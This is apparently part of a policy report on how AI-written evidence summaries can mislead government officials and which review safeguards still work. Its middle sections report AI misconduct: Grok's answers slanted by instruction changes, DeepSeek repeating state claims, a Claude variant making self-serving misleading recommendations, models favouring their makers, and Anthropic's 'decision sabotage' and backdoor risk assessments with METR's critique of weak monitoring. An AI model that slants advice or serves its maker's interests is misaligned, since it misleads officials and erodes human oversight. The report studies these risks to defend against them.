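The New York Times later put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. xAI could evidently shift Grok's answers but couldn't precisely control the direction in which they moved.

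That matters more for policy work than the posts about Hitler, which anyone would notice. A briefing that gives slightly more weight to a regulation's costs than to its benefits looks like ordinary judgement. Later the same month, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September the federal government made Grok available to any agency for 42 cents. Officials could therefore use a model whose maker had deliberately changed its political answers, though nobody has published evidence that a slanted answer from it affected their work.

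### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. Since 2023, China has required AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese developers have to control what their models write about politics. Users soon noticed that DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards agency, compared three DeepSeek models with several American ones. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of the Chinese Communist Party's inaccurate or misleading claims. An official cannot tell from this ratio how often to expect such claims, because it would be the same whether the rates were 4% and 1% or 80% and 20%.

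The agency had an interest in the result. The Trump administration had instructed it, in the AI Action Plan, to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. The agency also tested the models on claims that one government promotes, and a test using another government's claims might have ranked them differently. The main finding is still credible, because Chinese law requires this kind of control and anyone can repeat the Tiananmen question.

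The slant may hardly matter for most domestic policy, because a summary of research on a topic such as reading lessons has little to do with the Chinese Communist Party's interests. The danger is greater in a brief on Taiwan, trade or human rights, though an official would probably be on guard when reading one. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices early in 2025, mainly because of concerns about data security.

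Users can also alter a model they can download. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained one of DeepSeek's models to answer questions the original avoided. A ministry cannot do this with a model available only through its maker's service, as the leading American models usually are.

### The American requirement for "unbiased" models

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

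The Office of Management and Budget explained how to apply the order in a memo of December 2025, M-26-04. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts. At a minimum, a vendor has to supply:

- its rules on acceptable use
- a document describing the model and its limits
- guidance for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more, such as how the vendor trained the model, what its system prompt contains and how it did in bias tests. The agency should avoid demanding the most sensitive technical data, such as the model's numerical weights. A vendor that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

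Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, object that the government is imposing a slant of its own. The order's only example of an ideology to keep out is "diversity, equity and inclusion". Its description of that ideology includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of academic research as well as political slogans. Companies usually sell the same model to everyone, so they might also change what private users see in order to keep their federal contracts.

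Supporters can reply that the order covers only what the government buys, and that companies can largely comply by disclosing what they have done. They can also point to Google's image generator, which in 2024 gave historical figures the wrong race, apparently because the company had instructed it to show diverse people. The order is meant to stop deliberate instructions like this one that make output false.

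The effect on a research summary would depend on how vendors react. For example, a health agency might ask why black patients receive less pain relief than white ones, when some of the relevant studies examine unconscious bias among doctors. A cautious vendor may have trained its model to avoid that concept, and the summary would leave those studies out. The vendor would arguably have broken the truth-seeking condition, but a user is more likely to report an offensive phrase than a missing study.

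The demand for disclosure is the most useful part. If xAI had been required to show agencies each version of Grok's instructions, the agencies could have seen the February and July changes themselves. The demand for neutrality is harder to apply because someone has to decide what a neutral answer is, and Shu and colleagues found that even accurate summaries can lean one way.

### Anthropic's reports on influence over governments

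Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has named slanted advice to governments as a route to catastrophe in several of its risk reports. Its 2025 pilot report listed "decision sabotage within major governments". In February 2026 Anthropic defined this form of upstream influence as a model using a chance to "significantly shape the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers" to serve its own interests. Anthropic thought that governments accounted for most of the risk not tied to its models' use inside AI companies.

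Other developers have given this route less attention. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in 2025, but mainly as something people might use a model to do. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

In February, Anthropic gave three reasons why it thought Claude was unlikely to mislead a government, and rated the strength of each. The one it rated "strong" was that Claude showed no consistent tendency to sabotage decisions. To shape policy in its own interest, a model would have to choose what to show many officials over many conversations without raising suspicion, and Anthropic had seen no sign of goals that would sustain this. It had also tested Claude Gov, a version for classified government work, and found little or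 no change in measures of deception and sabotage. But it described its checks on government settings as "very lightweight". Models have sometimes deceived people in artificial tests, but this does not show that they do so when advising governments.

Anthropic's second reason, which it rated "moderate", is that governments adopt technology slowly, so Claude would have few chances to influence them. The whole assessment assumes that no major government relies on Claude heavily enough for it to sway high-stakes decisions. Official adoption is a poor measure of this reliance, because civil servants also use chatbots informally. Most of that informal use seems to involve other companies' models, which supports Anthropic's assessment of Claude but does not protect governments from slant in those other models.

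The third reason, rated "weak", was that officials would probably notice the slant. Anthropic expected it to show in the model's written reasoning or in "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations". But a brief can omit three studies without making a clumsy recommendation, and the officials who read it may never see the model's reasoning if a colleague pasted only the answer into the document.

Anthropic also conceded that it could not fully rule out that an adversary had planted a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in Claude. It knew of no successful attack of this kind. But it sees little of how governments use its models, which makes it hard to test them under realistic conditions.

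Such assessments can change quickly. In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The report left out the government route because only a few customers had access to the model, and it rated the overall risk as very low but higher than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats harm through outside customers as less likely than harm inside the company, and as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

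### METR's review in October 2026

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the August assessment that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

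This weakens the case about governments in particular. In February Anthropic had relied mostly on evidence that Claude has no tendency to sabotage decisions, the kind of evidence METR trusted least. An argument based on limited capability also stops holding as models improve. It may never have applied well to advice, since a model that can write a good research summary can already write a one-sided one.

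Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. A developer that lets outsiders publish this kind of criticism deserves some credit, since Monsanto's critics had to wait for a lawsuit to see that company's files. Even so, a government deciding whether Claude is safe to rely on has to work mainly from evidence that Anthropic selected.

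### Advice on AI law from an AI company's model

A model can favour its maker without having goals of its own. Every leading model comes from a company with a large stake in how governments regulate AI, and officials now use these models to research and draft policy, including policy on AI. This is like having a drug company's employee review the company's drug, except that readers may not know who did the review.

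In the autumn of 2026 a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), who follows the industry closely, judged in the commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, but defended its record and pointed to its support for a Californian safety law. People can recognise this kind of lobbying once they know whose bill it is. But if a congressional aide asks Claude to compare that bill with a rival one, Anthropic has supplied both the proposal and the tool used to judge it, and the aide's memo might mention neither fact.

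Such a slant could favour stricter or weaker rules. A large company can afford audits and paperwork that would ruin a small competitor, so it may gain from some strict laws and lose from others. The slant could also arise without anyone at the company intending it. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered controversial questions. xAI said the model knew who had made it and tried to match the company's views.

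Few measurements of deliberate slant exist. In Anthropic's automated tests, its models tended to express a more positive view of Anthropic and its leaders than of rival developers. Anthropic called this evidence anecdotal and said it did not amount to a tendency to sabotage. The company also tested a version of Claude that it had trained to refuse fewer requests, and found a mild increase in self-serving bias. This version made "somewhat misleading statements" when it recommended AI systems to users, but Anthropic does not generally use it to give advice. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better work by people suggests a similar bias, but it concerns the quality of work, not the interests of a company.

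None of these tests involved asking a model for advice on regulation. A simple test would give a model the same evidence about a proposed audit rule many times, changing only the name of the affected company. If the model recommended the rule in 70 of 100 trials that named a rival and 55 of 100 that named its own maker, the 15-point gap would be a rough measure of favouritism. The test would miss any preference that the companies share, such as for limits on their liability, because the answers would be the same whichever company was named.

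## Which safeguards still work when AI does the synthesis

Governments and scientists protected reviews from error and bias long before AI could write one, but most of their safeguards assume that people do the work. A published protocol is convincing partly because redoing a review to get a preferred answer would take months. A second screener helps because two people seldom overlook the same studies, and a named author has a reputation to lose. AI greatly reduces the work of a review, two models may overlook the same studies, and nobody can discipline a model. A safeguard may therefore fail if it depended on the work a review required, the independence of its screeners or the accountability of its author.

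### Two screeners who miss the same studies

Cochrane has at least two people select studies because one person will miss some. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a randomised trial in which single screeners missed an average of 13% of relevant studies and pairs missed 3%.

Suppose that 200 relevant studies exist and that each of two screeners misses 10% of them. The reviewers keep any study that either screener keeps, so they lose only the ones that both miss. If the errors are independent, that is 10% of 10%, or 1%, which is 2 studies. But the screeners may have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same items. If each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

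p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.8, this becomes:

0.01 + 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 8.2%

The second screener has caught only about 4 of the 20 studies that the first one missed, so the reviewers now lose about 16 studies instead of 2. They can still truthfully write that two screeners checked every record.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) provides figures for real pairs of screeners. People and models separately screened 1,131 records for a review of what eye gaze means in social situations, and the researchers later confirmed that 316 belonged in the review. The paper reports enough counts to calculate the correlations.

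| Pair of screeners | Missed by each | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, run twice in the same way | 55 and 54 | 40 | 9 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 55 and 72 | 21 | 13 | 0.17 |
| One researcher and GPT-5.4 | 54 and 55 | 9 | 9 | About 0 |
| One researcher and a team of four students | 54 and 56 | 6 | 10 | −0.08 |

Running the same model twice was not much better than running it once. Pairing a model with the researcher worked almost as well as using two sets of people, though GPT-5.4's errors overlapped more with the students' (a correlation of about 0.22). The comparison probably makes the researcher look better than they were, because they also decided which full papers were eligible. Nobody read the papers that both sets of people and both models had discarded, so the true number of shared misses could be higher.

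Tests on other tasks have found more overlap between different companies' models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which means that the panel was worth about as much as two independent judges:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The equivalent figure for people was between 4.0 and 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong at once.

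A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer. When screening studies, it is safer to keep any study that at least one screener marks for inclusion.

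Choosing models from different companies helps less than choosing an accurate one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the internal activity of 15 models to measure their errors on true-or-false claims. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but pairs of models accepted the same false claim at nearly the same rate in both cases. In one version of the test, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and in another it was slightly higher across families.

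More accurate models also tend to share more of their errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), but they make fewer errors overall. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Gemini 2.0 Flash missed 2 of 181 relevant studies across five reviews. With two screeners, a study is lost only if both miss it, so adding a second model that made the same errors would not have increased the number of missed studies. The newer Gemini 3 missed 23% of relevant studies in the gaze review, where relevance was a matter of interpretation. A ministry therefore has to test a model on its own question and, where the decision is important, pair it with a person.

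### Protocols when a review takes two days

Reviewers publish their question and methods in a protocol before they start, so that they cannot change them to suit the results. A date on a protocol used to be good evidence that the plan came first. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026) covers reviews that declared some use of AI. Among those with a registered protocol, the median time from registration to submission was 267 days. The developers of Otto-SR, an AI tool, say that it did the work of 12 reviews in two days.

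With a system that fast, a team could try several versions of a review in private and then register a protocol for the one it liked. Suppose that each reasonable set of instructions has a 20% chance of producing the answer that a ministry wants. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting that answer at least once in ten is:

1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A protocol still helps stop honest reviewers from unintentionally favouring the result they expected. To restrain dishonest reviewers, the ministry would need to record every AI run in a log its own staff could not edit, or have an outside body conduct the review.

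The protocol should also state how well the AI must perform before anyone relies on it. In *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, a published protocol, reviewers plan to test a model on batches of 300 abstracts and refine its instructions until it agrees with two people at least 98% of the time. Fixing a threshold in advance is good practice, but the threshold should be for sensitivity, the share of relevant abstracts the model keeps. If only 6 of the 300 abstracts are relevant, a model that discards all 300 will still reach 98% agreement.

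### Full data and declared interests

Access to full trial reports guards against unpublished and selectively reported results, such as those for Tamiflu. It matters just as much when a model does the synthesis. The team that reanalysed Study 329 checked the forms of only a third of the patients, but a model could search all of them and pass the doubtful ones to a doctor. Agencies would need the legal right to obtain the reports. They would also need a secure system for reading them, because some providers may store what users enter or train future models on it, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* warns.

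Disclosure of interests was meant to reveal sponsors, but it relies on authors reporting their own interests. An official who uses Claude to summarise the evidence on AI regulation can truthfully declare no interests, although the model's maker has a large one. A useful declaration would name the model version, include the instructions it received, and state whether its maker would gain or lose from the policy. Experiments on disclosure suggest that few readers would discount the summary enough, but researchers could later use the declarations to compare the conclusions of different models, as Barnes and Bero compared those of reviewers with and without tobacco money.

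### GRADE and the language of uncertainty

Readers can easily give weak evidence the same weight as strong evidence. To prevent this, Cochrane's reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence on each important outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means they are very confident the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the two probably differ substantially.

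Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

- flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies
- results that conflict without a good explanation
- people, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- too little data for a precise estimate
- signs of publication bias.

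They can also raise the rating, usually for observational evidence, if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose. They have to explain each change, so a critic can challenge a particular step.

A GRADE rating is only as reliable as the information behind it. Someone who rated only the published antidepressant trials would have seen no sign of the missing ones, and might have left the certainty rating at high even though the effect was inflated. Reviewers can reduce this risk by searching registers and regulators' files for unpublished trials before they rate publication bias.

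The particular risk with AI is that a model can complete a GRADE assessment without anyone having made the judgements. Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes a related problem with Nesta's evidence tool. Its developers first asked a model to award each document up to five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users could not tell how the model had arrived at them. In the current version, the model only classifies each document by type. Fixed rules then turn the type into a score and penalise causal studies with small samples.

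Anyone can now see why a document got its score, which is an improvement. But the model judges a document's type from its title and abstract, and systematic reviews rank highest. A review that omits a third of the trials could therefore score as highly as a complete one. A GRADE assessment would at least require someone to consider whether trials were missing, so officials should not treat the two ratings as equivalent.

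Calibrated uncertainty language, such as the IPCC's "very likely", was meant to prevent vague statements of risk. It loses its meaning if a model writes "very likely" because the phrase suits the sentence and nobody has estimated a probability. Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't provide that estimate. In a small test of 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models could give the same wrong answer with high confidence. The brief should therefore link each such phrase to the calculation or expert judgement behind it. Software could also compare a brief with its source and flag any finding that has lost its "low certainty" label. This would be an inexpensive defence against the kind of omission that ministers made with BSE.

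### Outside reviewers and public reasons

Outside review is meant to catch errors that authors miss in their own work. It already failed when the IPCC's authors had too many comments to answer, and AI can produce drafts and comments faster than people can read them. Reviewers who use the same model as the authors may also lose their independence, so at least some should work without it. The organisers could ask these reviewers a narrow question that uses their expertise, such as which important studies are missing. AI would be more useful for tedious checks, such as tracing the Himalayan glacier date to its source.

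Governments publish reasons so that people can challenge arbitrary decisions. But a model can write a convincing explanation for a decision already made, so officials need to record their reasons as they work. Someone must also be answerable for those reasons. In its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub*, the British government's Analysis Function makes analysts responsible for validating AI output and for the resulting advice. This is a sound rule, but Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) points out that people cannot oversee AI properly without enough time, expertise and authority to challenge it.

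AI could improve the public record because a model can give a reason for every abstract it discards, which would take people much longer. If ministries published these reasons, a researcher whose trial was left out could find out why.

The table summarises how well each safeguard works when AI does the synthesis.

| Safeguard | What it was built to prevent | What AI changes | Does it still work? | What to add |
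|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol published in advance | Changing the methods to suit the result | Cost: a team can try many versions first | Less well | A log of every run and a minimum sensitivity |
| Two independent screeners | One person's oversights | Independence: models share errors | Poorly with one model run twice, well with a person and a good model | A test of how far their errors overlap |
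| Disclosure of interests | Hidden sponsors | Accountability: the interested party may be the model's maker | Partly | The model, its instructions and its maker's stake |
| Access to full data | Unpublished and selectively reported results | Cost: reading the data is cheaper | Yes, and it could work better | Legal access and secure systems |
| GRADE | Treating weak evidence as strong | Accountability: a model can rate evidence without anyone's judgement | Yes, if a person can defend each rating | A named rater and a search of trial registers |
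| Calibrated uncertainty language | Vague statements of risk | Accountability: the words may have no estimate behind them | Partly | The basis for each term and a check that it reaches the brief |
| Outside review | Errors that authors cannot see | Cost and independence: more text, and reviewers may use the same model | Less well | Some reviewers who work without the model |
| Public record of reasons | Arbitrary decisions | Cost and accountability: a model can write reasons afterwards | Partly | Records made during the work and a named official |

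### RAISE and the joint position of four review organisations

The most detailed standards for AI in reviews are the Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis recommendations, known as RAISE. Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that more than 30 people from evidence organisations around the world helped develop them. The first version appeared in September 2024, and there are now three papers. One sets out what reviewers, methods researchers, organisations and software developers should do, another covers building and testing tools, and the last covers choosing and using them. RAISE is guidance, so nobody has to follow it unless an organisation adopts it.

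In November 2025, four organisations that publish reviews endorsed its aims: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their joint position, by Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, applies to people who write reviews for them. These authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not undermine the review's methods or integrity. They remain responsible for the result and must keep AI under human oversight. They should plan its use in the protocol and declare it wherever it makes or suggests a judgement, for example about which studies to include. They need not usually declare help with spelling or grammar. The declaration should give:

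- the tool's name and version, and when the authors used it
- what they used it for
- why it is suitable, with evidence from tests
- who funded the tool, and any interests the authors have in it
- its limitations and how they might affect the review.

Flemyng and colleagues also call on developers to publish their tests and their tools' weaknesses, but the four organisations cannot make them do so.

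RAISE includes a framework to help reviewers decide whether to use a tool. As Flemyng and Lenkewitz explain in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, reviewers examine the tool's purpose, training and test data, performance, ease of use, terms and documentation. They then go ahead, go ahead with precautions, or stop. They should consider stopping if, for example, they can't audit the output or only the developer has tested the performance claims. By that standard, reviewers should hesitate to use otto-SR until other teams have tested it. For screening and data extraction, reviewers should test the tool within their own review. If a model drafts text or helps to frame the question, a person should check what it wrote.

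RAISE does not set an acceptable error rate. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on one, and Cochrane says there is no consensus even on how accurate a review by people should be. Until researchers agree, review authors can largely decide whether their own tool is good enough. The joint position also has no rule for reviewers who use two AI screeners, although the gaze review suggests that the choice of pair matters a great deal. Flemyng and colleagues do suggest AI as a second screener in rapid reviews that would otherwise have only one person, which is safer than using two AI screeners.

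The evidence on compliance is poor, and most of it predates the joint position. In May 2025 Bastounis and colleagues searched for reviews with a formal statement on AI use and found 188, of which only two reported the instructions given to the model. That is partly excusable, since 92% had used AI solely for writing. But only 42% mentioned a registered protocol, about half reported that two people had screened the abstracts, and 8.5% rated the certainty of the evidence, so many reviewers were not using the older safeguards either. Lai and colleagues scored the reporting in studies that tested models on review tasks. The average was 0.12 out of 1 for protocols and 0.30 for model details.

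Some reviewers do better. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, used models from DeepSeek and Mistral to screen the abstracts separately, and a person settled their disagreements. The review includes the exact instructions given to the models and warns against treating agreement between them as proof of accuracy.

A ministry that writes its own evidence brief does not have to follow the joint position, but some agencies that advise governments have their own policies. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* reports that both NICE and Canada's Drug Agency want AI use in reviews to be transparent and rigorous.

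### The CRAFT principles for policymakers

Fourie and colleagues wrote the 2026 CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) for policymakers, so the principles cover briefs and draft policies as well as reviews.

| Principle | What policymakers should do |
|---|---|
| Control | Choose the model, data and infrastructure deliberately, and stay able to do the work without AI |
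| Rigour | Check AI output against the original sources and with experts |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision that the model contributed to |
| Fairness | Look for people and views that the model has left out, and find other sources on them |
| Transparency | Say where and how they used AI, in more detail if it affected the substance |

Fairness is the most useful addition to the rules for reviewers, because officials applying it must look for omissions, which rigour alone would not reveal. However, the principles include no method for finding what a model has left out and no standard for how much checking is enough.

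Fourie and colleagues are academics at Stellenbosch University in South Africa. No government has to follow their principles, and they have published no evidence that officials do. They followed their own rule on transparency by disclosing that a model had helped them collect and combine sources, criticise parts of the text and draft a table. A finance ministry or cabinet office could give the principles more force by considering only proposals that have a named official and a statement of how AI was used.

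### Rerunning the review

AI also makes some new checks practical, such as repeating a review with different models and instructions to see whether the answer changes. A single run can't show how much the results vary. Figalová and colleagues found that two identical runs of GPT-5.4 differed on 94 records, 29 of which belonged in the review. The way they submitted the records seemed to matter more. GPT-5.4 found 83% of the relevant studies when it received the records in batches of about 100, but only 67% when it received all 1,131 at once.

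A ministry could plan 20 runs in advance, with different models, wording and batch sizes. It would need to publish all the results, because otherwise officials could pick the one they liked. If the average effect of a programme was above the funding threshold in 11 runs and below it in nine, the minister would know that the evidence did not settle whether the programme met the threshold. This is a smaller version of what Palpacuer's team did with 9,216 analyses.

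Agreement between the runs would be much less informative. In the invented parenting example, twenty searches of the journals would all miss the three unpublished studies.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An official could ask two models separately whether programme A works better than programme B, and whether B works better than A. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. In some tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false, and such contradictions were enough to show that at least 11% were false. But the method cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong.

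### Commissioning an opposing brief

Government Communications gives the example of a researcher who asks a model to "Summarise findings that demonstrate the positive impact of X on Y" and passes the one-sided result to decision makers. A second official could ask for the strongest opposing case, ideally with a different model and a separate search. This might now take an afternoon instead of the weeks another team used to need.

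The main benefit would be finding missing studies. Once somebody has found one, an official can easily open it, confirm that it is relevant and recalculate the average. In the parenting example, finding just one of the three unpublished studies would be enough to reverse the decision.

Opposing briefs can create false balance, because a model can write a plausible case against almost anything, including the finding that passive smoking is harmful. A minister who receives one brief from each side may conclude that the evidence is evenly divided, as the tobacco industry's reviews made it seem. Having models argue with each other may not help much either. Figalová and colleagues cite a screening study in which averaging the scores of several cheap models worked well, but adding a debate or an AI judge did not consistently improve the results. To avoid false balance, an opposing brief should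 list missing studies and overlooked flaws, with the effect of each on the result, and leave out general arguments.

### Would the checks cancel the time saved?

AI can save time even when a researcher also screens the studies. This matters because officials use AI to save time, and they may object that eight safeguards and two new checks would use up all the time saved. In the gaze review, the researcher spent about 20 hours on screening and the students spent about 27 hours between them. A run of GPT-5.4 needed 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention. Replacing the students with the model would have cut the total from 47 hours to about 20. The reviewers would have missed 9 of the 316 relevant studies instead of 6, and would have had almost the same number of full papers to read.

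Other methods save more time but carry more risk. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) describes a method that accepts a decision only when three models agree. People first screen 10% to 20% of the abstracts to test the models, and abandon the method if it performs badly. They also decide the cases on which the models disagree, which were about a fifth of the total, so they would screen roughly a third of the abstracts overall. But in one of the six datasets, all three models wrongly excluded the same 15% of the relevant studies. Newer models may do better than the old ones tested.

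The evidence is mixed on whether dropping the second screener changes a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one study in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases, and another in which it changed none. Because a second AI screener takes less than half an hour, even an official in a hurry has little reason to take the risk.

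Several of the other additions need little staff time, because software can automatically log every run, save the instructions and list the discarded studies. Human screening, outside review and obtaining unpublished data are expensive, so ministries could reserve them for reviews that will determine a rule or a large budget, such as the ratings that control US foster-care money. For an ordinary briefing, a log, a named official and a second run with different instructions would add perhaps an hour. If an official doesn't have that hour, the official should tell the minister in the brief that nobody has checked it.
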